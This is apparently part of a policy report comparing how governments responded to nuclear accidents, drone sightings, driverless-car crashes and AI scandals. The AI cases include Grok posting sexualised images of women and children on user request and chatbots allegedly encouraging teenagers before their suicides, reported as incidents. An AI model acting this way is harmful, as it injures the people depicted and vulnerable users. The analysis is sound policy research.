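Public support for nuclear power fell in many countries after Fukushima, but few took drastic action. In the United States, a CBS News poll found 43% in favour of building more plants, down from 57% in 2008. The government ordered inspections and stronger defences against floods and power failures. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, searched American official documents and found no sign that anyone had considered producing less nuclear power. France also ordered a "hardened safety core" of protected emergency equipment. In both countries, official reports attributed the accident mainly to an extraordinary natural disaster that was unlikely to happen at home.

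Germany responded very differently. Its anti-nuclear movement had fought individual power stations for years, and the country completed no new commercial reactors after 1989, as Clean Energy Wire's *Why Germany phasing out nuclear power and why now* explains. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which led to new street protests months before the accident in Japan.

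Three days after the tsunami, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that suspended the extension and took the seven oldest reactors out of service. On 27 March the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg's election to lead a state government for the first time. A government-appointed ethics commission then recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June parliament voted to close the last reactor by the end of 2022. The decision largely restored the policy of Merkel's predecessors, and the historian Uekoetter (2012) describes it as the final step in "a long farewell" to nuclear power.

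Hoffman and Durlak offer three reasons why Germany acted and the other two countries did not. Germany had a renewable energy industry ready to expand, activists who could draw on close cultural and political ties with Japan, and an ethics commission that gave the government a reason to change course. The first reason is the most persuasive, because the share of German electricity from renewables had risen from 10% in 2005 to 20% in 2011. The ties with Japan are a weaker explanation, since the United States has had ties at least as close since 1945. The commission began work only after the moratorium, so it may have justified a decision that Merkel had already partly made.

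Italy left nuclear power less directly after Chernobyl. In a November 1987 referendum, between 70% and 80% of voters supported each of three proposals to repeal parts of the country's nuclear laws. The proposals concerned the choice of sites, payments to local authorities and projects abroad, not the closure of existing reactors. Political leaders nevertheless treated the vote as a rejection of nuclear power. The government suspended new construction for five years, and the last reactors had closed by 1990. Nuclear power had supplied only a few per cent of Italy's electricity, and oil, gas and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors, could replace it.

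Sweden decided to phase out nuclear power after Three Mile Island, an accident on another continent that killed nobody. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* reports that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Sweden and Canada, barely changed in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France. Yet 76% of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. All three options on the ballot were versions of a phase-out, so the result does not show whether a majority preferred a phase-out to continued use under stricter rules.

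These contrasts suggest that politics and energy supply mattered more than the accident. Countries that chose to abandon nuclear power had an organised movement, a party or referendum campaign that could use the issue, and some idea of how to replace the electricity. No single condition was enough. The United States had plenty of coal and gas but little political pressure to close reactors. Before France's 2012 election, the Socialists and Greens pledged to close 24 reactors by 2025, as The Japan Times' *Plebicites first step in pulling nuclear plug* (2012) reported. The Socialists won, but France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, and only two of the reactors had closed by then.

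Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion from 12 established democracies in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*. They suggest that policy is most likely to change when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has major political allies, and that protest is more likely where campaigners can draw on an existing debate and organisations. They developed these hypotheses from the responses to Fukushima, so the same responses cannot be used to test them independently.

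The comparison has other limits. Fallout from Chernobyl varied between countries, so they did not experience quite the same event. Movements, sympathetic parties and substitutes also tend to occur together, because a strong movement can win subsidies for renewable energy. We cannot tell which of these factors mattered most by comparing only a handful of countries.

Comparing Germany's responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima avoids some of these problems. Germany adopted the more drastic policy after Fukushima, although Chernobyl was much closer and left fallout on German soil. In 1986, the West German government kept its reactors and created an environment ministry. By 2011, the Greens had served in a national government, the country had already passed a phase-out law, and renewables were supplying a fifth of its electricity.

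### Does the death toll predict the response?

The table places the main cases on the response scale. The entries for movements and substitutes are rough judgements. A phase-out counts as step 5 because it ends a whole class of technology indefinitely, even if the last plant will keep running for years.

| Accident and place of response | Deaths from the accident | Who or what got the blame | Prior movement | Substitute | Response and step | Time to response | Reversed? |
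|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso, European Community | None at the time | The company | Weak | None for chemicals as a whole | Safety and information rules (1–2) | 6 years | No, later extended |
| Bhopal, India | 3,787 confirmed, perhaps over 15,000 | The company | Weak | Other pesticides | Plant closed (3), safety law (2) | At once, then about 18 months | No |
| Bhopal, United States | As above, all in India | The company | Moderate | None for chemicals as a whole | Reporting and emergency plans (1) | 22 months | No |
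| Three Mile Island, United States | None | The company and regulators | Strong | Coal | Pause in new licences (4), stricter rules (2) | Months | Pause ended in 1980 |
| Three Mile Island, Sweden | None | Disputed | Strong | Partial | Phase-out by 2010 (5) | About 1 year | Yes, in 2010 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | About 30 within months, thousands projected | Operators, then the design | Suppressed at first | Limited | Safety changes (2) | Months | No |
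| Chernobyl, Italy | As above, none in Italy at the time | The technology | Strong | Oil, gas and imports | Moratorium (4), then closure (5) | About 18 months | Attempted, but voters refused in 2011 |
| Fukushima, Japan | 1 from radiation, about 2,000 after evacuation | The company and regulators | Moderate | Imported fuel | Reactors idle (4), new safety rules (2) | About 14 months until all were idle | Partly, from 2015 |
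| Fukushima, Germany | As above, none in Germany | The technology | Strong | Renewables and coal | Moratorium (4), phase-out (5) | 3 days, then under 4 months | No |
| Fukushima, France and United States | As above, none in either | Natural disaster | Limited | Limited in France, ample in the US | Safety upgrades (2) | Months | No |

The death toll poorly predicts how severe the response will be. Bhopal had the most confirmed deaths and led mainly to gradual regulation, while Three Mile Island had none and led to a pause in the United States and a planned phase-out in Sweden. Every country in the table that reached step 5 did so after an accident abroad that killed nobody at home.

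The Bhopal gas leak was sudden and horrifying and killed thousands of people in a single city, which makes it a hard case for any theory that treats alarm as a response to harm. But it seemed to reveal a badly run plant, and campaigners had no general alternative to chemical production to propose. Three Mile Island is equally hard to explain with a theory based on visible damage. It fits Slovic's idea of signal value better, since in three national polls soon afterwards, between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. An existing anti-nuclear movement could also argue that no more nuclear plants should be built.

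Within a single technology, the number of deaths may still affect opinion. Chernobyl was the deadliest of the three nuclear accidents by most estimates, and public acceptance of nuclear power fell most after it. But three accidents are too few to establish a pattern, and Chernobyl also released the most radiation and affected the most countries. It had surprisingly little effect on domestic policy. The Soviet authorities modified other reactors of the same type and restarted the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl, one of which ran until 2000. Political repression partly explains this. Ukraine's parliament suspended the construction of new reactors in 1990, after gaining some independence, but lifted the suspension in 1993 during an energy shortage.

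### How long the changes lasted

Public support tends to recover after an accident, though not always completely. Across Europe, opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl and then subsided, but Bauer and colleagues report that acceptance did not return to its earlier level. Acceptance recovered further from the mid-1990s, when supporters began to present nuclear power as a response to climate change, and fell again after 2011.

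The American record is harder to interpret because opinion changed slowly, which makes it difficult to attribute the change to one accident. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Rosa, describes majority support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it and firm opposition after Chernobyl. In a March 1999 poll, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour, an acceptance score of 0.30. However, IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports Rosa as saying that Chernobyl had little effect and that much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s.

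American opposition to nuclear energy has since eased. In 2025, 61% of Americans favoured using it, one point below the 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* People remain warier of a plant near their homes. Gallup (2026) found that 53% opposed one in their area and 45% favoured it, compared with 63% and 34% in 2001.

Worldwide, nuclear accidents interrupted the industry's growth but did not end it. Hoffman and Durlak count one reactor closure in 1986 and 28 over the following four years, but nuclear output almost doubled between 1985 and 2010. In the United States, France, Japan and Germany, nuclear power supplied a larger share of electricity in 1990 than in 1985, despite Chernobyl.

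National bans on nuclear power have lasted longer than the opinions that helped produce them, although some have been reversed. Sweden's parliament voted to let new reactors replace old ones in 2010, the year its phase-out was due to be complete, and Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025. Italy's government planned a return to nuclear power, but more than 90% of voters rejected it in a referendum three months after Fukushima. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although most Germans told pollsters at the time that this was a mistake.

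## When did drone and driverless-car incidents lead to a grounding?

Decisions to give up nuclear power took months or years of politics, but officials who halted drones or driverless cars have often done so within days or weeks of an incident, because they already had the authority. Most of these halts were brief or applied to one company, and there is little sign that the public had demanded them.

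### Airspace closed over uncertain sightings

People fly most civilian drones by remote control, so the three drone cases here are not clearly AI incidents. They are still useful because officials had to act before they knew what had happened, which could easily be true after an AI incident.

In December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for 30 hours during the Christmas peak. The closure disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers, as Thompson reported in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue* (2019). Police collected 129 sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible. They concluded that at least two drones had been flying but never found the operators.

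The evidence for drones at Gatwick is weaker than the number of witnesses suggests. Creedy's *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry* (2018) reports that the local police chief admitted some people might have seen police drones. The trade site sUAS News, which is critical of the official account, reported in *Gatwick drone disruption data delivers* (2023) that the aviation regulator acknowledged in 2021 that it had no description of the drone. Police also arrested a couple who had been at work when the sightings began and who later received £200,000 in damages.

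The lasting measure was a wider exclusion zone around airports. Special restrictions had applied within 1 km of an airport's boundary since July 2018, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Gatwick Airport drone chaos*. In March 2019 the government extended the zone to about 5 km. It was still in force in 2023, when the Spiked opinion piece *The truth about the Gatwick drone incident* complained that a child could be fined £2,500 for flying a toy helicopter in a garden inside it. The wider zone belongs at step 2 of the response scale, because pilots can still fly in it with permission and elsewhere under the usual rules.

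In late 2024, people in New Jersey reported thousands of mysterious drones. The main effect was public alarm. Federal agencies said they had "not identified anything anomalous" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) and attributed most sightings to ordinary aircraft or lawful drones. In mid-December, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nonetheless banned drone flights in 22 areas of New Jersey and 30 areas of New York. Federal security agencies had asked for the bans, according to WHYY's *Mystery drone sightings continue in New Jersey and across the U.S*. OPB's *Federal regulators prohibit drone flights in dozens of locations across New Jersey* (2024) quotes the homeland security department as saying that the restrictions were a precaution and that there was no threat to public safety.

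Each New Jersey ban covered a radius of one nautical mile, up to a height of 400 feet, according to Straight Arrow News' *FAA enforces emergency drone ban across New Jersey*. The bans stopped one use, flying over particular sites, which is step 3. They expired in mid-January 2025. By then, the FBI had found no suspects and recovered no drones, according to The War Zone's *FBI’s New Jersey Drone Scare Investigation Has No Suspects*. Martin's *Drones Over New Jersey Were Cleared by FAA* (2025) reports that the White House later said the FAA had authorised most of the drones.

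It is unclear whether the bans calmed people. Enigma Labs, a company that collects reports of unexplained objects, told NBC New York that reports dropped immediately after the ban began. But 14 of the 49 reports it received from five eastern states in January came after the restrictions had expired. If many people were mistaking planes for drones, a drone ban could not have removed the planes they were seeing.

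Denmark took the broadest measure. It banned all civilian drone flights from 29 September to 3 October 2025, with exemptions only for urgent work of public importance, according to Xinhua's *Denmark bans civilian drone flights nationwide ahead of EU meeting* (2025). Copenhagen was about to host a meeting of European leaders, and drone sightings from 22 September had closed several airports. The army later reported drones over military sites. AFP's *Denmark bans civilian drone flights due to EU summit* (2025) reported that the government hinted Russia might be involved, which Moscow denied.

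The Danish ban formally belongs at step 4 because it suspended a whole class of technology, but it did not imply that civilian drones were dangerous. According to the BBC's *Denmark bans all civilian drone flights ahead of European summit*, the transport ministry wanted to "simplify security work", since police could more easily spot a hostile drone if nobody else was flying one. OSW's *Drones over Denmark* (2025) reports that Denmark also called up reservists and received several hundred troops and advisers from its allies. A five-day ban of this kind has little in common with an open-ended halt to AI development, although both are at step 4. The length of a stop and the reason for it therefore matter as much as how much it covers.

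### How Arizona stopped Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated vehicle. The federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash second by second.

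The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not correctly predict her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards a phone.

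The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing factors. People could therefore have blamed any of these four parties, but most of this detail was not yet public when officials decided what to do.

Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day. A week later, Governor Doug Ducey ordered Arizona's transport department to suspend the company's testing, calling a police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming". In 2016 he had welcomed Uber's cars to the state "with open arms and wide open roads" (Schwartz, *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*, 2018). The order belongs at step 3, but it initially had little effect because Uber had already stopped testing.

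Other companies kept testing. Arizona had not changed its testing rules by November 2019, and the NTSB pointed out that another developer could still test there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, which its officials said the crash had significantly influenced. The guidance called for a second operator or extra training above 25 mph, but companies did not have to apply for a permit. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

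### What Cruise did not tell its regulator

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

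California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that it had moved again. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

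A law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 people and gave a different account of the video. It concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the whole recording, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. It found no evidence that staff intended to mislead them. But more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings, and the staff who briefed officials never mentioned it aloud. The firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" in its findings, which Cruise published.

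Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging, and the company had still not corrected it ten days later. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

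The DMV knew on 3 October that a driverless car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the fleet keep running for three more weeks. It acted after learning about the dragging, but that news was evidence of both a dangerous fault and a company withholding facts. The order relies on both, so nobody can tell whether the department would have suspended a company that had been open about the same fault. Uber's case shows that a suspension does not require concealment.

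There is still good reason to expect concealment to make regulators harsher. According to the order, Cruise's omission hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars. Officials can let a company continue under conditions only while they believe what it tells them. Once they stop believing it, a suspension is one of the few safe options left. Duties at step 1 can therefore lead to stops at step 3, because a company that hides an incident breaks a rule the regulator can enforce. The same could happen to an AI developer that left something out of an incident report.

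Under the order, Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it chose to pause all its driving nationwide. In December 2024 its owner, GM, stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited the time and resources the business needed, so the suspension may have contributed to Cruise's end without directly causing it.

### Waymo's recent failures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had some large failures since then, but the responses were milder. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo suspended its own service. City legislators held a hearing in March 2026, but a hearing imposes no duty, so it falls below step 1.

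In San Antonio, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded lane and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo voluntarily recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The blackout affected far more cars than the Cruise collision, but it did not involve a dragged pedestrian or a withheld video. The blackout and the Cruise collision differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered.

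### Why the stops were fast, and why they were limited

| Incident | Who acted, and how soon | What stopped | How long | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, 2018 | Government, about 3 months | Drone flights near airports without permission | Still in force in 2023 | 2 |
| New Jersey, 2024 | FAA, about a month after the first sightings | Drone flights over listed sites | About 30 days | 3 |
| Denmark, 2025 | Government, within a week | Nearly all civilian drone flights | 5 days | 4 |
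| Tempe, 2018 | Governor, 8 days | Uber's tests in Arizona | Uber resumed in Pittsburgh after 9 months | 3 |
| Cruise, 2023 | DMV, 22 days | Cruise's driverless cars in California | No set end | 3 |
| Waymo blackout, 2025 | Waymo, the same day | Its own San Francisco service | Temporary | None |

Officials could order each of these stops without waiting for a legislature. The FAA can close airspace by issuing a notice. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the state's rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. A company that asks for a hearing stays suspended while it waits. Arizona did not require a permit for tests with a person in the car, but the governor could instruct the transport department directly. By contrast, Congress took about 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, even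 with bills already drafted. Where no official has similar authority over an AI system, a government that wants to stop it may have to pass a law first.

The same powers also limited the groundings. A permit belongs to one company, so suspending it doesn't stop competitors from operating. The American flight restrictions applied to particular places and had an end date, so extending them would have required a new decision. Cruise's suspension was less likely to lapse unnoticed because it lasted until the company satisfied the department that it had fixed the problems.

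The public also loses little when one company stops operating if others offer much the same thing. While Uber's cars were off Pittsburgh's streets, its competitor Argo AI became the main company testing there. A city can suspend one robotaxi company without giving up the technology, whereas Germany needed another source of electricity before it could give up nuclear power.

### Did the public want the cars stopped?

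The Tempe crash offers the best evidence on opinion because pollsters had asked about driverless cars before it. In May 2017, 54% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about the development of driverless vehicles, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. In surveys by AAA, a motoring organisation, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018).

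The April poll had a margin of error of 4 points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. If the December poll's margin was similar, a change of more than about 5.7 points is unlikely to be chance, so the 10-point rise was probably real. But 78% had been afraid in early 2017, before anyone had died this way, so the crash reversed only part of a recent decline in fear.

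*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) used an online survey that happened to run from two weeks before the crash until the end of April, and compared 1,409 people by the date they answered. General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash, and all but perceived safety recovered within about a month. That may explain why AAA still found 71% of respondents afraid to ride in driverless cars about a year later (*AAA Survey*, AASHTO Journal), since fear of riding is closer to perceived safety than to general approval.

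None of these questions was about whether the government should stop the cars. Bike Pittsburgh's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) came closer. It reports what 795 people in and around Pittsburgh, where Uber had been testing, thought of particular rules. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted companies to report safety incidents (step 1). They split evenly between "yes", "no" and "not sure" on a 25 mph limit and on requiring two safety drivers (both step 2). About 70% still approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground. The cycling group recruited people through its website, its email list and news articles, and nearly half were members, so the results do not represent the city. But they show that people who share the road with these cars, and might identify with Herzberg, could react to her death without wanting a halt.

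Some 37% of respondents said the death had made them more negative about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 60% reported no change. In their comments, many expressed distrust of Uber and how it had handled the death, while fewer expressed distrust of the technology. That matches Arizona's decision to suspend one company, but experiments on blame for driverless-car crashes better test whether blame affects the remedy people choose.

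No published poll seems to have measured San Francisco opinion in the weeks after the Cruise collision. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by GrowSF, a local political group that favours driverless cars, compares opinion in September 2023, the month before the collision, with opinion in July 2025. Over that time support rose from 44% to 67% and opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). Support may have dipped in between, but if so it had recovered by 2025. The DMV suspended Cruise when the city was narrowly against driverless cars, but it let Waymo continue, which suggests that it was responding more to Cruise's conduct than to general hostility.

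Driverless cars still faced opposition in November 2025, when a San Francisco supervisor was campaigning to let counties ban them, according to KQED's *Waymos*. A county with that power could stop every company's cars after an incident, whereas suspending one firm's permit stops only that firm's cars.

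## What followed scandals over deepfakes, face recognition and chatbots?

Scandals over deepfakes, face recognition and chatbots have led to bans more often than driverless-car crashes have. Nearly all of these bans cover one use of AI or one age group (step 3 of the response scale). A popular explanation, that people could picture the victims, fits the chatbot laws fairly well, but several cities banned face recognition before the public knew the name of anyone police had wrongly arrested because of it.

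### Sexual deepfakes, from Taylor Swift to Grok

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered to show a real person doing something they never did. In January 2024, users of the social network X spread sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for about two days. Within a week, senators proposed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July, but the House let it lapse.

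Congress passed the Take It Down Act after its sponsors built their case mostly around victims who were not famous, such as Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nude pictures of her. The House approved the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to prepare, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces that requirement.

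The criminal offence belongs at step 3 because it outlaws one use of AI, and the removal duty belongs at step 2. Neither prohibits the programs that make the images. It is hard to say how much Swift's case contributed. The law came sixteen months after the images, about as long as Congress took to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. It also covers genuine photographs, which victims had struggled to get removed long before AI could fake them.

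The next scandal involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that these two countries were the first to block it.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and restored it on 1 February. It kept the option of suspending Grok again if it found violations, according to SpaceDaily. Malaysia blocked Grok from 11 to 23 January and restored access after X confirmed new safeguards, as TRT World's *Malaysia restores access to Musk's Grok after deepfake safeguards added* (2026) reports. The Philippines was the third country to block Grok and the first to lift its block, after about a week. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes*,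 xAI had persuaded the authorities there that it could modify the chatbot sufficiently.

RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, described the blocks as an "important regulatory pivot" by governments that had been slow to regulate AI. The blocks came quickly, but all three governments lifted them within about three weeks in exchange for promises from the company, much as aviation and motoring regulators have lifted groundings. Each block belongs at step 3 because it stopped one firm's product.

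The permanent rules came from Europe, and the Grok scandal sped up some that were already planned. In 2025 the British Parliament had made it an offence to create or request a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Ministers had not yet brought the offence into force when the uproar began, but they signed the necessary order within days, according to LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*. The government had also promised in December 2025 to ban "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images, and that ban became part of the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that the new offences apply to companies as well as individuals, and that the act introduces a 48-hour removal duty like the American one. Chatbots such as Grok must also protect users from illegal content,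 according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, without including a ban on nudification. The European Parliament added one to its version, which it adopted by 569 votes to 45. That version also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and relaxed some obligations for companies (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities can remove a product from the market (Euronews, 2026).

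The EU ban treats specialised apps and general chatbots differently. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such images, or any other system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it from making them. Nudification apps are therefore banned outright (step 3), while a chatbot such as Grok can stay on sale if it has adequate safeguards (step 2). European legislators banned the use that had caused the scandal while making the rest of AI regulation less demanding.

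### What Americans said about Grok

The best evidence of how the public reacted comes from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The polling firm asked 1,087 American adults open questions between 23 March and 3 April 2026, recorded their spoken answers and sorted them into categories. The largest category of responses to the Grok scandal was outrage and disgust, at 34%. Another 13% said they had not heard of it. Many respondents blamed Musk personally.

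The answers were so strong largely because interviewers told respondents, as part of the question, that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. Anyone who had missed the scandal learned of it then, so the 34% measures how people felt on hearing those figures rather than how many were already angry. More than two months after three governments had blocked the service, the share who hadn't heard of the scandal was probably higher than the 13% who said so, because respondents had to volunteer that answer and others who hadn't heard of it may simply have condemned it.

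Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) did not ask what the government should do. Some answers suggest that people wanted someone punished, which is different from wanting to stop a technology. One woman from Louisiana thought that Musk and "this whole company" should be behind bars. The firm also found that people's opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about Musk. A well-known owner may therefore make a scandal more memorable while directing the anger at one person.

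Job loss worried more people in the survey than sexual deepfakes did. When interviewers quoted an AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition. Slingshot still called the reaction to Grok the most visceral, and legislators have found it much easier to ban nudification than the replacement of office workers.

### Face recognition and the protests of 2020

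Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, such as driving-licence portraits. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, after software had matched his licence photograph to a poor image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours for a theft he hadn't committed. Police in New Jersey had jailed Nijeer Parks for ten days in 2019 after a similar mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. All three are Black, as are most other people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match.

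The earliest bans on face recognition passed before the public had heard of these arrests, so the arrests could not have prompted them. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using the technology, and Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed within about two months. The public first heard about Williams on 24 June 2020, the day Boston's council voted unanimously for its own ban, and about Parks six months later.

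Supporters of the early bans had to ask people to imagine a victim, but they could cite two tests. The 2018 study *Gender Shades*, by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached almost 35% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 1% for lighter-skinned men. The study did not measure the risk of a wrongful arrest, because the programs were not identifying suspects. Later that year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning for bans, ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software and got 28 false matches with police mugshots.

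In June 2020 three large technology companies announced limits on their face-recognition software after a killing that had nothing to do with the technology. A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May by kneeling on his neck, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose face-recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell its own to American police forces until there was a national law. Amazon had resisted demands for such limits from the ACLU and some of its own employees since 2018.

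The protests turned face recognition from mostly a matter of privacy and accuracy into part of a national dispute about police power. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of change in an issue's image as a cause of abrupt policy change. Proposals for bans were also ready, since campaigners had already drafted them and several cities had adopted them. Boston, Portland in Oregon, New Orleans and Minneapolis all passed bans in the nine months after Floyd's death. Portland's went furthest because it also covered private businesses such as shops and hotels. A bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology never reached a vote.

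National polls did not show public demand for these bans. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2019 found that 59% of Americans thought it acceptable for police to use face recognition to assess security threats in public places, and 15% thought it unacceptable. In late 2021, Pew asked whether widespread police use would be good or bad for society, and 46% said good, 27% said bad and the rest were unsure. The questions differ too much to reveal a trend, and people in San Francisco or Boston may well have been more hostile than the country as a whole. Still, the bans are better evidence that organised campaigners can succeed in a sympathetic city than that the public wanted the technology stopped.

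That may be why some of the limits on police use of face recognition did not last. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021, then let them resume in 2022 under accuracy and reporting rules. New Orleans relaxed its ban the same year, when violent crime was the city's main political issue. California legislators let a three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. San Francisco's ban has survived, although the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

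The company moratoria lasted longer but had less effect. Amazon extended its own indefinitely in 2021. Police mostly bought face recognition from specialist suppliers, which made no such promise, so departments could still get it. The response scale counts a company's decision to stop only if a government ordered it. IBM and Microsoft both asked Congress for national rules, but Congress has still not passed them.

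Detroit had named local victims of wrongful arrest, yet it responded more mildly than San Francisco had to hypothetical cases. Its council renewed the city's face-recognition contract in September 2020, three months after the Williams case became public. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to a step 2 rule that police would not arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

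### Chatbots and teenage suicides

Chatbot legislation fits the popular explanation best, because the same families appear at almost every stage. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long emotional relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died within a year.

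Whether the chatbots caused these deaths is still disputed. Suicide usually has several causes, and no jury will decide the Garcia case or several others because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle them. Legislators acted without a verdict, but they had chat logs that families could quote in hearings and parents who were willing to speak.

Character.AI restricted teenagers' access before any legislature had forced it to. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the start date as 25 November. If a government had ordered this, it would belong at step 3, because it removed the company's main product from an entire age group.

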